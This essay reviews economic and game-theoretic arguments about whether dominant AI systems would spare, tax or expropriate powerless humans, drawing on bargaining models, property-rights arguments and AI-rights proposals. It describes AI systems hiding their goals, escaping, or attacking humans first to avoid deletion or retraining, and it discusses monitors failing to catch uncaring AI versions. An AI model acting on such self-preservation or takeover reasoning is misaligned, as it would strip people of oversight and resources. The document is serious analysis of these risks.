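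Thompson expects a superintelligent AI system to be very patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But its patience also depends on what it could do with the resources now. If it can double whatever it takes every year by reinvesting it, a unit next year is worth only half a unit today, so δ is at most 0.5 however long it expects to live. It should also discount the future if a rival may take its human subjects away. With a 50% yearly return on investment and a 20% yearly chance of losing control of the humans, δ is 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53, which is barely enough for restraint in the example. AI systems might therefore be least patient when their economy is growing fastest or when they are still fighting over who rules.

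A ruler's long-term interest also protects people only if those who act for the ruler share it. The Spanish Crown's interest in keeping taxpayers alive did little to protect the people whom colonists sent to mine gold on Hispaniola. An AI system that directly controlled everything would avoid this problem, but one that delegated to other AI systems might not.

The argument also depends on human output being valuable to the AI system. If the system could produce just as much without humans, harming them would not reduce what it could take later, so patience would not restrain it.

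Thompson's result makes him doubt the popular safety idea of building AI systems that care only about the near future. Carlsmith and others have suggested that such systems would have less reason to seek power. Thompson replies that a short-sighted system that already had power would be the most likely to take everything. Both claims can be true. Bales's stock-trading system, which cares only about the next minute, has no reason to conquer anyone, but it would rule badly if someone else put it in charge.

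Thompson also suggests that a dominant AI system might limit itself, for example by fixing its tax rate in advance, because people produce more when they expect to keep what they make. Some human rulers have done this. But an unstoppable ruler cannot easily make its promises credible, since nobody could punish it for breaking them. People would have to judge it by its record, and even a century of good behavior would not guarantee that it would leave them alone if it found a better use for their land.

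### Humans who have not made the goods yet

In the last game, the AI system has only one chance to take from humans, so it gains nothing from what they produce later. This might happen if many AI systems had weak claims to the same people. Humans move first and decide whether to produce a lot of zinc or only enough for themselves.

If they produce a lot, the AI system steals it. They can foresee this, so they produce only what they need. The AI system then has three options. It can steal what little there is, worth *s*. It can ignore them and do something else, worth *I*. Or it can pay in advance for zinc that they will make later. If it receives the zinc it gets *E*, but it has to wait, so the deal is worth only β*E* to it now, where β is its discount factor within the deal. Because *E* > *I* > *s*, it pays in advance if

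β ≥ *I*/*E*,

and ignores humans otherwise. If the zinc is worth 100 and ignoring humans is worth 60, it pays as long as β is at least 0.6. Humans then deliver, because the AI system would otherwise take whatever they had.

Thompson adapts this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Each producer has a selfish reason not to build up a stock that the AI system would steal, so nobody has to organise a strike.

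But this strategy protects only what does not yet exist. Land, houses and human bodies already exist, so an AI system that wanted the ground under a farm would have no reason to wait. Thompson also assumes that the AI system cannot force people to work, as the Spanish did on Hispaniola and the Māori invaders did on the Chatham Islands.

### How much restraint is worth

| What humans still have | When the AI system holds back | What it then does | What it does otherwise |
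|---|---|---|---|
| The ability to punish theft | *C* < *H* | Trades | Steals |
| Rival rulers to flee to | δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*) | Takes part of their output every period | Takes everything, and people flee |
| One ruler with a lasting interest in their output | δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*) | Takes part of their output every period | Takes everything, and output falls |
| Only goods they have not yet made | β ≥ *I*/*E* | Pays in advance | Leaves them at subsistence |

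Thompson says that human welfare gets worse at each step. The payoffs clearly show this only at the first step, when people go from selling their zinc to permanently losing some of it to theft. He assumes that humans lose as much to skimming as to taxation, and people the AI system pays in advance do as well as ordinary traders. But people lose security throughout. Being able to sue a thief is safer than only being able to move away, which is safer than depending entirely on the ruler's patience. In the last game, people have to be ready to live at subsistence, and they will stay there if the AI system is unwilling to wait.

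Thompson accepts that a dominant AI system might enslave humans. He thinks it would be a rational slave-owner, providing food, healthcare and education where these made people more productive. A self-interested owner would avoid pointless cruelty, but would improve people's lives only where it gained from doing so. If people could never regain their freedom, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe on most definitions, even though it had survived. Thompson's argument is therefore mainly evidence against extinction and total plunder.

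He concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions to hold at once. Humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI system is short-sighted. These conditions are probably related, which makes his conclusion less reassuring than it sounds. An AI system strong enough to ignore every government could probably also close the borders. Suppose each condition has a 30% chance of holding. The chance that all three hold is 2.7% if they are independent, but 30% if they always occur together.

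Thompson also considers an AI system that wants nothing humans own but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that humans could pay it to pollute less. To do so, they would need something it wanted and a way to make it keep the bargain.

### Property as a rule that everyone relies on

In most of these games, the AI system spares humans because they produce something. Guive gives a reason that could apply even to people who no longer produce anything. He asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion of wealth, excluding federal property. The law forbids it, but the other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, or easily win a civil war. They hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but Guive thinks the main reason is that seizing everything in Alaska would destroy trust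 in property everywhere.

A factory owner in Ohio would wonder whether her state was next. She might stop investing, and so might her suppliers. Even people who kept their property would find less to buy. Guive gives the example of the Bolsheviks, who nationalised industry, requisitioned crops and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. The economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated from these policies. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse the attack on property caused.

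On this view, property rights solve a coordination problem. Everyone benefits from agreeing on who owns what, and the existing rule is the easiest to agree on because everyone already knows it. Even AI systems that did not like humans, fear them or trade with them would leave human property alone, because they would rely on the same rule for their own.

A rough calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose humans own a fraction *h* of all wealth, and AI systems could seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. Each AI system's wealth would grow by a factor of *h*/(1 − *h*). Suppose each also thinks that the seizure would raise its own chance of later losing everything by *p*. Leaving aside any wider damage to the economy, it would favour the seizure if roughly

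*h*/(1 − *h*) > *p*.

If humans own 20% of all wealth, *p* has to be at least 25% to deter the AI systems from robbing them. If humans own 1%, a *p* of just over 1% is enough. In this respect humans would be safer if they were poor, because the AI systems would have less to gain. But the value of *p* depends on what rule the AI systems would adopt after the robbery.

Guive recognises three alternative rules that would exclude humans from owning property. Under one, a single superintelligent system owns everything. Under another, only beings with superhuman skill at coordinating can own property. Under the third, only AI systems can. If AI systems could switch to one of these rules and trust it to last, they could rob humans without making themselves much less secure.

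He grants that the argument fails if one AI system quickly becomes stronger than everyone else combined, because it would no longer have to worry about alarming the others. He thinks this could happen if AI systems rapidly improved their own software without needing more chips, and he gives that a 5–10% chance. He doubts that AI systems could agree perfectly, even if they were better than humans at coordinating, because each might hide information or break its promises later. They might jointly build another AI system to enforce their agreement, but one of them could secretly build a back door into it.

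Guive's reply about a rule for AI systems alone is less convincing. He says that most divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that future conflicts might just as well be between mixed coalitions of humans and AI systems, but the boundary between humans and AI systems is unusually clear. If Alaskans lost their property, Ohioans could fear being next, but an AI system that saw this happen to humans wouldn't have to worry about being counted as one. Settlers in the United States took Native land for generations and stayed fairly confident in their own land titles, because they thought only other people's land would be seized.

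Guive recalls the Lutheran pastor Martin Niemöller, who at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Guive takes this as a reason to expect AI systems to worry about attacks on others. But Niemöller became alarmed too late to help the first victims. To prevent the seizure, enough AI systems would have to see the danger beforehand and act on it.

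### Shared law or shared values

Hanson made a broader version of this case in his 2009 essay *Prefer law to values*. He had asked his students what sort of robots they would want, and most wanted weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. Experts at a workshop were happy to have impressive robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

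Hanson asks readers to imagine that they have to leave their country and choose another. They would want friends, cheap goods, work that used their skills, and protection from robbery and violence. They would probably not look for a country whose inhabitants were sickly, or study surveys of national values. Someone choosing where to retire would care less about work but just as much about protection. He thinks people should judge robots the same way. Humans could live on their savings among far more capable robots, as long as the robots kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves.

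Law has a practical advantage over values because outsiders can more easily check whether an AI system follows it. A neighbour can find out whether the system paid for a field, but would struggle to find out whether it wishes the former owner well. Law also does not require everyone to share the same values, since people who disagree about religion manage to live under one law.

A commenter on the essay objected that powerful people have usually cheated when they could, so shared law works only if something prevents power from becoming too concentrated. Hanson sees a related problem with immigration to a democracy, where newcomers might vote to overturn the law that protects everyone else. AI systems that far outnumbered humans might be able to take human property legally by changing the law.

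The retirement comparison also assumes that people can choose among several countries and perhaps "leave", in Thompson's terms, if one becomes dangerous. Humans in a world with one set of AI rulers could not leave.

Even a law that AI systems applied equally to everyone might protect humans poorly, because AI systems may not need the rules that matter most to human survival. Both groups would want a rule against theft. But AI systems don't breathe, so they would have no selfish reason to keep the air clean, and an equal right to pollute would benefit them much more than it would benefit humans.

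### Giving AI systems something to lose

Guive and Hanson describe a legal order that would also protect humans. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose a way to create one while humans still have power. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that present law pushes humans and AI systems towards war. AI systems are property, so a company may delete or retrain any system whose goals differ from its own. The company would have good reason to do so, since a system that shares 80% of its goals is worth more to it than one that shares 40%. A capable system could foresee this and try to disable humans first.

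One model of the conflict uses illustrative payoffs. In it, to "attack" means to try to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. Shutting down an AI system counts as an attack.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **Humans do not attack** | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking gives 5,000 rather than 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 rather than nothing against an attacker. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though peace would have given each of them 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which depends only on the order of the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because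 it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening AI systems with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to delete them. A promise not to delete them would be hard to believe, since humans could later withdraw it. A peace treaty would not solve the problem either, because if one side broke it, the other might not survive to take the matter to court.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to sign ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, much as corporations can, but they would not need the right to vote. For example, humans might give an AI system computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each deal would be small enough for courts to enforce, and both sides would gain from it. Over many years the gains could become enormous, and an attack would end them. Fines would also begin to deter AI systems, because they would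 have property that courts could take away.

One can add trade to the table as an illustration. Suppose peace lets each side gain an extra *G* over the long run. Peace is then worth 3,000 + *G*, which is more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack if *G* is above 2,000. But attacking is still the best response to an attacker, so war remains possible if each side expects it. Let *q* be the probability that the other side will be peaceful. Peace is the better choice if

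*q* > 1,000/(*G* − 1,000).

Each side has to think the other at least 50% likely to be peaceful when *G* is 3,000, but only 10% likely when *G* is 11,000. If the gains from trade are as large as Salib and Goldstein expect, peace could last despite a lot of mistrust.

However, Salib and Goldstein don't claim that contracts would restrain the most capable systems. Their proposal covers the wide range between low-power systems, which humans can reliably control, and high-power systems, which could reliably overpower humanity. A high-power system might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. But they think humans may still be useful to AI systems much smarter than people, in which case many impressive systems would not count as high-power.

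This exception matters a great deal for the inference from powerlessness, because humans who can still shut down or seriously damage AI systems have not fully lost control. The proposal might make it safer to live with AI systems of roughly human ability, but it mostly leaves open what would happen once humans were powerless. AI systems could also use their earnings to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein consider this danger and still expect the rights to reduce the risk overall. Even if they are right, courts that can fine an AI system today may be unable to after a century of trade has made it far richer than the state.

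### Barnett's proposal

Barnett's post *Consider granting AIs freedom* draws on Salib and Goldstein's work. He expects that the first AI systems with their own long-term goals will be too weak to take over the world. These systems have a reason to hide their goals or try to escape as long as humans can alter or delete them at will. If they could own property and make contracts, many of them could pursue their goals openly. An AI system of roughly human ability that only wanted paperclips would do better to earn money and buy them than to steal and risk deactivation. Barnett would combine such freedoms with some controls and would not give AI systems every right they asked for. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) similarly proposes replacing control by threats with a social contract between humans and AI systems.

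A commenter replied that an AI system would want more than the law allowed, wherever humans set the limits. It could get more paperclips if it owned property, and perhaps more still if it also secretly released a virus, since AI systems don't get sick. The commenter imagined an AI system that could double its wealth by killing certain humans, but had a 40% chance of being caught. If it lost everything when caught, it would still gain on average, ending up with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth.

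Barnett answered that societies usually change their rules when people start to benefit from cheating, and that human norms have largely developed because they helped people cooperate, so rational AI systems facing similar problems should adopt similar norms. The commenter thought this overlooked how much most people want others' approval. Police and judges can deal with a small minority who don't care about the rules, but not if nearly everyone, including the police and judges, obeys the rules only when they benefit from doing so.

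The most serious objection was that AI systems might all agree to kill humans and divide their property. Barnett replied that as humans became weaker, they would be easier to kill, but there would be less reason to kill them. Hunter-gatherers hardly ever get in the way of what people in industrial countries want, so few people have a reason to fight them. This is a good argument against expecting AI systems to start a war to remove a rival. It is weaker if they want the land on which humans live, because people can be in the way without being a threat.

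Barnett considers this possibility too, since humans often kill wild animals by clearing forests. He thinks humans would do better than wild animals because they can negotiate, and might also upgrade their abilities to keep up with AI systems. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents can usually find a deal that both prefer to war, because war wastes resources. The commenter replied that such a deal might simply be extortion.

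How much the weaker side keeps depends on its leverage, meaning what it can withhold from the stronger side or the losses it can inflict. Suppose human property is worth 100 to the AI systems, and they are certain to win a war but would lose 60 fighting it. They would accept any deal that gave them more than 40, so humans could keep almost 60. If the AI systems would lose only 5, humans could keep at most 5.

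Barnett thought that even extortion might leave humans better off than if AI had never existed, because AI systems would make the economy much larger. If the economy became a hundred times larger and humans kept 5% of it, they would have five times as much as the whole world has today. But humans could keep that 5% only as long as the AI systems would lose at least as much by taking it as they would gain.

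## When the weaker group has nothing left to bargain with

Most reasons for sparing a weaker group depend on what it produces or the damage it could do. Both may matter less as AI systems become more capable. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni (2026) uses a bargaining model to work out what humans could then expect. Mohseni argues that mutualism, a relationship that benefits both partners, will not last between humans and AI systems as AI grows more capable, unless AI systems care about humans. This challenges some people's hope that the relationship will stay good for both because each will go on needing the other.

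### What a bargain guarantees

Suppose a village catches 100 tonnes of fish a year. A company arrives and demands half the catch, threatening to dam the river if the villagers refuse. The dam would cut their catch to 40 tonnes, so they accept the deal and keep 50. The company gets its fish without paying for a dam, so both sides do better than they would have without a deal, but the village has only half of what it had before the company came.

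If talks fail, the village gets 40 tonnes, which is its disagreement payoff. Before the two sides met, it had 100 tonnes, which is its baseline. Nobody accepts a deal worth less than their disagreement payoff, so bargaining protects the 40 tonnes but not the rest of the baseline.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett claims that even extortion would not leave humans worse off than a baseline in which AI had never existed. He might be right if the gains from AI are very large and humans get some of them, but he needs a reason to expect that humans will. He acknowledged that he had not fully defended the claim.

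### The model

In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI system divide resources such as land and energy. Humans get a share *x* and the AI system keeps the rest. For his calculations, Mohseni mostly uses this human payoff:

*u*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*sx*)

Here *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. Each extra unit of resources helps humans less than the one before, and their payoff never goes above 1. He sets the human baseline at 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63, which is what humans would get from all the resources if *s* were 1. If AI makes resources *s* times as productive, humans can reach the baseline with only 1/*s* of the resources.

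The AI system has a goal of its own, and its capability is how much of that goal it could achieve if it had all the resources and human help. Humans stop helping if their share of the resources is too small, for example because they need to eat to work.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x*ₕ | The share humans need to be as well off as before AI |
| *m* | The smallest share that keeps human work going |
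| κ | The AI system's capability |
| θ | Independence, the fraction of its productivity that the AI system keeps without human help |
| γ | The cost humans can impose on the AI system if talks fail, as a fraction of κ |
| δ | The fraction of their baseline that humans lose if talks fail |
| *p* | The AI system's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |
| α | Alignment, the weight the AI system gives to the human payoff, from 0 to 1 |

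The AI system's payoff is (1 − α) times how much of its goal it achieves, plus α times the human payoff. It does not depend on the human payoff when α = 0, and depends only on the human payoff when α = 1.

### When trade is enough

An AI system with α = 0 gives humans resources only if it gains by doing so. If it gives them a share *x* that keeps them working, it achieves κ(1 − *x*). If talks fail, it works alone and suffers whatever damage humans can do, so it achieves κ(θ − γ). It therefore prefers a deal only if

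*x* < 1 − θ + γ.

Humans are better off than before AI only if *x* is above *x*ₕ. Both can be true only if

*x*ₕ < (1 − θ) + γ.

The first term on the right is how much the AI system depends on humans, and the second is the harm humans can do to it. Together, these make up humans' leverage. An indifferent AI system will leave humans as well off as they used to be only while their leverage exceeds the share they need.

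If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, humans need a tenth of all resources. Suppose a tenth is also enough to keep them working, and they can't damage the AI system. Trade can then sustain them only while independence is below 0.9. At an independence of 0.7, the AI system would give up as much as 30% of the resources to keep human help, which is three times what humans need. At 0.95, it would give up at most 5%, which is half of what they need.

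The condition does not depend on the AI system's capability, because capability multiplies both what the system can achieve with humans and what it can achieve alone. A vastly superhuman system that still needed people to run its power stations would have to give them something in return, whereas a much weaker system that needed nobody would not.

Threats do become less effective as the AI system becomes more capable. If humans can destroy 100 units of what the AI system wants, γ is 0.2 when the system's capability is 500, and that alone would secure the tenth they need. When its capability is 5,000, the same damage makes γ only 0.02. At full independence, the AI system would then give up less than 2% of the resources to avoid a fight. To keep the threat as effective, humans would have to become more destructive as fast as the AI system became more productive, which would create its own dangers.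 Mohseni also does not count a relationship held together only by threats as mutualism, because the AI system would be better off without humans.

Even if a good enough deal is possible, the two sides may agree on a worse one. Mohseni uses a standard solution to bargaining problems, which picks the share that maximises

(human gain)^(1 − *p*) × (AI gain)^*p*,

where each side measures its gain from what it would get if talks failed. Take the AI system with an independence of 0.7, and suppose that humans would lose half their baseline if talks failed and need 5% of resources to keep working. With equal bargaining power, humans get about 13.5% of the resources, more than the tenth they need. If *p* is 0.9, they get about 6%, and their payoff falls to roughly three quarters of the baseline. The AI system still needs them exactly as much as before.

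An AI system with all the bargaining power would give humans only enough to keep them working or enough to stop them walking away, whichever is more, even if it could do nothing without them. Mohseni also describes an illustrative path on which the AI system's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together. On that path, a good enough deal remains possible until independence reaches about 0.67, but if the AI system doesn't care about humans, they fall below their baseline when independence is only about 0.34.

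Economists often object that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, since even a system that does everything better gains by leaving some work to people. Mohseni accepts this but says it shows only that humans add something, so independence is below 1, not that they add more than they need. In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) analyses an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. People still earn wages, because their work frees up computing power for other uses. But they earn no more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

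AI systems might also compete for human workers. This would raise humans' share, but only to 1 − θ, where the winning system gains nothing by hiring them. If people add 3% to what an AI system can produce, no system will bid more than 3% for them, even with a hundred rivals.

Mohseni argues that very unequal partnerships in nature last because the stronger side still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. Almost all complex cells contain mitochondria, which supply them with energy and descend from bacteria that once lived independently. But a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do the job it still needed them for. Similarly, the number of horses in America fell when farmers bought tractors. Domesticated animals can do well for a long time, but people decide how many of them there are and what they are for. Anyone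 who takes comfort from comparing humans to mitochondria would have to show that AI systems will never find a substitute for humans.

### How much an AI system would have to care

Once an AI system needs nothing from humans and has nothing to fear from them, they can keep their old standard of living through a deal only if it cares about them. To leave them the share *x*ₕ, it gives up κ*x*ₕ of its own goal, and in return the human payoff rises from zero to the baseline, *b*. This is worth it only if α*b* is greater than (1 − α)κ*x*ₕ, which means that α has to be at least

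κ*x*ₕ / (κ*x*ₕ + *b*).

If the AI system has a capability of 1,000 and people get a tenth of the resources, it gives up 100 units of its goal to raise the human payoff by 0.63. To do so, it has to value a unit of human payoff about 158 times as much as a unit of its goal, so α has to be at least 0.994. If resources are a thousand times as productive in human hands, people need only a thousandth of them. The AI system then gives up 1 unit, and α has to be at least 0.61.

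| Capability | Least alignment if *s* stays at 10 | Least alignment if *s* rises as fast as capability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.9994 | 0.61 |

These are lower bounds, and they hold no matter how the two sides reach a deal. If the AI system has all the bargaining power, the exact requirements at a capability of 1,000 are 0.996 and 0.73.

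The second column approaches 1 only because of what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. An AI system's goal is insatiable if, as the system becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources, relative to that unit's value to humans, grows without limit. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible meets this definition, since it can make more paperclips from each acre as it improves. Bales's stock-trading system does not, because it needs one answer in the next minute. The premise can also fail if the amount of resources humans need shrinks quickly enough, as in the third column. Mohseni doubts that this amount can shrink forever, because people need land, food and energy.

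The near-perfect alignment of 0.994 that the formula requires depends on how one scores the AI system's goal. If a system cares about the *fraction* of all possible paperclips that it makes, rather than the number, it loses a tenth of its goal by leaving humans a tenth of the resources, whether it can make a thousand paperclips or a trillion. The formula then requires an alignment of only 0.14. So a system that became attached to people while it was weak might or might not abandon them as it grew stronger, depending on whether its goal is more like maximizing the fraction or the number. We can't use a theorem to determine which kind of goal training will produce.

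Mohseni tested how much this matters by running the model at 16,384 combinations of settings, once with goals whose value grew with capability and once with goals whose value did not. In both cases, trade alone kept humans above their baseline in 37% of the combinations. When the goal's value grew, 42% of the combinations required an alignment of at least 0.9, but when it didn't grow, none required that much, though 63% still required some alignment. These percentages are shares of the combinations he chose to test, not probabilities of real-world outcomes.

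An AI system may also care about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as reported satisfaction, instead of welfare itself. In the model, a system with a nominal alignment of 0.99 whose stand-in is one tenth faithful behaves like one with an alignment of about 0.91. Neither level of alignment would be enough at a capability of 1,000 if *s* stayed at 10.

Barnett's most hopeful case is an AI system with modest goals, which could easily afford to keep people comfortable. Mohseni agrees that such a system would have little reason to harm people who want only comfort. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI system, and then it has to care enough to accept correction, which would interfere with whatever goals it has. If full human control would thwart its goal half the time, and people put a quarter of their total weight on having control, α may have to be as high as

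0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67,

however capable the system is. More effective human oversight would raise the requirement, because the system would have more to lose by accepting it. This is Bales's disenfranchisement in numerical form. Someone who doesn't think that losing a say is bad in itself can put less weight on control.

### Promises that the stronger side cannot make

Humans might try to settle the terms early, while AI systems still need them. Suppose that humans and an AI system now get 50 each. If humans allow the system to become much stronger, there will be 1,000 to divide, and it promises them 200. But once it is stronger, it can offer them 10, and they will have to accept. If humans foresee this, they stop its development, and both sides stay at 50, although both would have preferred the promised 200 and 800. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and use it to explain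 why countries sometimes go to war with a rising power that would willingly have promised restraint.

Mohseni proves that if the AI system could make a binding promise about the share humans would get later, humans would never halt a transition that could have left both sides better off. Without such a promise, whether they halt depends on how much they expect to lose. In his example, capability rises from 2 to 100 and the human loss from conflict rises from 20% to 80% of the baseline. He tries many combinations of later independence and bargaining power. Humans halt a transition that could have benefited both sides in 65% of the combinations if the AI system does not care about them, and in 86% if its alignment is 0.8.

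Greater alignment makes halting more common here because it improves what people already have. In the example, an AI system with an alignment of 0.8 gives humans all the resources while it is weak, so they have more to lose when it becomes strong and less generous. Halting disappears only when alignment is very close to 1. Humans could therefore have good reason to doubt that an AI system that treats them very well now will continue to do so.

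In this part of the model, humans can still halt the AI system. Mohseni concludes that they should set up any commitment device during this period, because later they would have to negotiate it from a weaker position. But the device would have to bind a system that might eventually outthink whoever enforces it. People also have trouble making promises that AI systems can believe, which *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats as one of the main obstacles to deals. That post also expresses doubt that there will be a large and clearly recognisable range of deals that both sides would want.

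### Caring as a competitive disadvantage

So far we have assumed that the AI system's goals are fixed. In practice, people and AI systems will copy, modify and retire many different versions, and the most common versions may not be the kindest. An AI system that leaves a tenth of its resources to humans has only nine tenths for growth. If versions spread in proportion to the resources they keep, a version that leaves humans nothing will spread faster than one that shares, unless something penalises it.

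In the model, monitors detect an uncaring version with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ of its resources. The uncaring version spreads if

σ*q* < *x*ₐ,

where *x*ₐ is the share that caring versions leave to humans. Take *x*ₐ = 0.1 and a penalty of half its resources. If monitors catch 30% of uncaring systems, the expected penalty is 0.15, and caring versions win. If monitors catch only 15%, the expected penalty is 0.075 and uncaring versions take over. A more generous AI population needs better policing, because generosity costs its members more.

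Policing is harder to maintain if the monitors are AI systems from the same population. Suppose that monitors would catch 30% of uncaring systems if they were all caring, and that this rate falls in proportion to the share of monitors that are uncaring. Uncaring systems then die out if they make up less than a third of the population, but above that tipping point they are caught too rarely and spread until no others remain.

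Mohseni simulates this with five versions whose alignment ranges from 0 to 0.999. At the start, 80% of the population has an alignment of 0.99 or more. With a fixed population, the average human payoff falls below the baseline when capability reaches about 180. This happens at about 110 with slow selection among the versions, and at about 7 with fast selection. He also assumes that evaluation gets worse as capability grows. Without that assumption, humans stay above the baseline for longer.

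One very caring AI system cannot make up for the rest, because any system that cares a little about humans would rather let another system support humans. If AI systems grow by keeping resources, those that give more to humans become a smaller part of the economy. The human share then eventually falls to *x*ₕ or lower if even one system with resources is insufficiently aligned.

This result assumes that systems that keep more for themselves spread more. Today, developers choose which models to copy and which to retire, and their customers choose what to buy, so a model that is useful to people can spread even if it gives everything away. Mohseni counts such choices as sanctions and compares them to the breeding of domestic animals. These choices could limit the spread of uncaring versions for as long as humans make them, but if a group were powerless, someone else would be choosing.

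### Suppliers who can be replaced

AI systems might depend on some humans much more than on others. If two towns can each supply an AI system with all the copper it needs, they undercut each other until neither gets more than it would without a deal. This happens even if the AI system would stop working without copper, because whenever one town asks for more, the other can ask for slightly less and win the sale. The towns could keep the price up only by selling jointly.

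Dependence on humanity therefore protects only the people who control something that the AI system can't get elsewhere, such as the factories that make advanced chips. Mohseni considers a case where an elite of 5% of the population controls what the AI system needs. Even without any alignment, the elite stays above its baseline until independence reaches 0.92. To stay above its own baseline, the rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 when independence is only 0.5, and 0.96 when independence is 0.9.

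That gap comes from the assumption that ordinary people have less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose from conflict. If both figures were the same for ordinary people as for the elite, ordinary people would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. The assumption is plausible, since an AI system can replace an office worker far more easily than it can replace the owner of the only suitable chip factory. But because the gap depends on this assumption, the example illustrates how inequality could arise without showing how large it would be.

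Many proposals for keeping AI under human control rely on governments or companies controlling computing power. If Mohseni is right, this preserves human leverage, but only for the few people who control that computing power. Everyone else would depend on how those people treated them, and might already be powerless before any AI system became powerful.

### Cheap enough to keep

A common reply is that AI could make the economy so large that supporting humans would take almost none of its resources. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive while an AI system industrialised the planet would probably delay the system by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay would probably lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Redwood Research still expects industrial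 expansion to wipe out humanity if an AI system in full control has no motive to prevent it.

Yudkowsky addresses the same reply in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If an AI system surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 0.000000045% of the energy it could collect. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Losing $77 would hardly affect Arnault, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay it.

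The comparison with Arnault is less convincing for an AI system that cares slightly about humans. Arnault could not give $77 to everyone on Earth, because that would cost over $600 billion, whereas an AI system would probably have only one humanity to provide for. The comparison does work for a system that does not care at all, since it would gain nothing from even a tiny sacrifice.

Mohseni's model has no separate variable for survival, but one can extend it to show how much "slightly" could mean. Suppose that human survival takes a billionth of all resources, and that the AI system counts it as worth 0.1 units of human payoff. At a capability of 1,000, the system gives up a millionth of a unit by sparing humanity, so an alignment of about 0.00001 is enough. Restoring humans to their baseline required an alignment of 0.994 at the same capability. But at a capability of a billion, the system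 would give up a whole unit by sparing humanity, and the required alignment would be 0.91. If the goal really is insatiable in Mohseni's sense, human survival can take a tiny fraction of the system's resources and still be more than the system is willing to give up.

Training on human writing might give AI systems, while they are not yet that capable, the small amount of care for humans that human survival requires. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares this care to the reluctance people would probably feel about letting a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out. It would be a reason to expect humans to survive, but not to expect them to keep much influence or much of the world's wealth.

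### Left alone or bound by law

An AI system that needs nothing from humans might leave them alone, as in Barnett's comparison with hunter-gatherers. In the model, humans would then keep their baseline even if talks failed, so δ is 0. Mohseni accepts this but distinguishes two claims. The first, that mutualism ends when an AI system neither needs humans nor cares about them, is true whatever δ is. The second, that humans end up worse off than before, also requires δ to be above 0.

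Restrepo argues that people as a group might lose nothing, because they could always set up a zone without AI and live as they did before. If a small fraction of workers did so, they would produce what such workers used to earn, while the rest of the economy would lose output equal to what they earn now. In a competitive economy that already uses its workers in the most productive way, the move cannot raise total output. The workers must therefore already earn at least as much in total as they did before AI, though some may earn less.

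The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo points out that if land or energy is scarce too, the zone has to compete for it with the AI economy. He still expects humans to do well, partly because AI would help expand the supply of these resources and partly because people own them. Even if wages fell, the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would be higher than before.

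Mohseni and Restrepo therefore disagree mostly about whether humans keep what they own. In Restrepo's model, people have legal title to their land, and rising demand makes them richer. In Mohseni's model, humans may lose part of what they had when talks fail, and δ determines how much. An AI system can cause such a loss without war or theft if it can outbid people for land and energy, because those who own neither become poorer. But if most people own some land, the same bidding could make them rich. How widely humans own scarce resources, and whether anyone enforces their ownership, may matter more to them than how capable the AI systems are.

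Laws might protect ownership for a long time, but Mohseni replies that rights such as those Salib and Goldstein propose can restrain an AI system only while trade or the threat of punishment matters enough to it. Both may matter less as the system becomes stronger. If humans lost all leverage, something else would have to enforce the law. This could be another AI system, or a constraint inside the AI system itself, which would be a form of alignment. If AI remains a tool, the same problem arises with the people who control it, and the α in the model then measures how much they care about everyone else.

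Mohseni is too quick to reply that an AI enforcer's care for humans is what matters. On Guive's account of property, AI systems might enforce a rule that protects humans because their own wealth depends on that rule. In the model, this would appear as a large γ that humans did nothing to create. It would vanish if AI systems switched to a rule that left humans out.

### Worse off or destroyed

For humans who are completely powerless, facing an AI system that does not care about them, the model's answer is simple. With θ = 1, γ = 0 and α = 0, the AI system gains nothing from any deal, so there is none, and humans get

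(1 − δ) × baseline.

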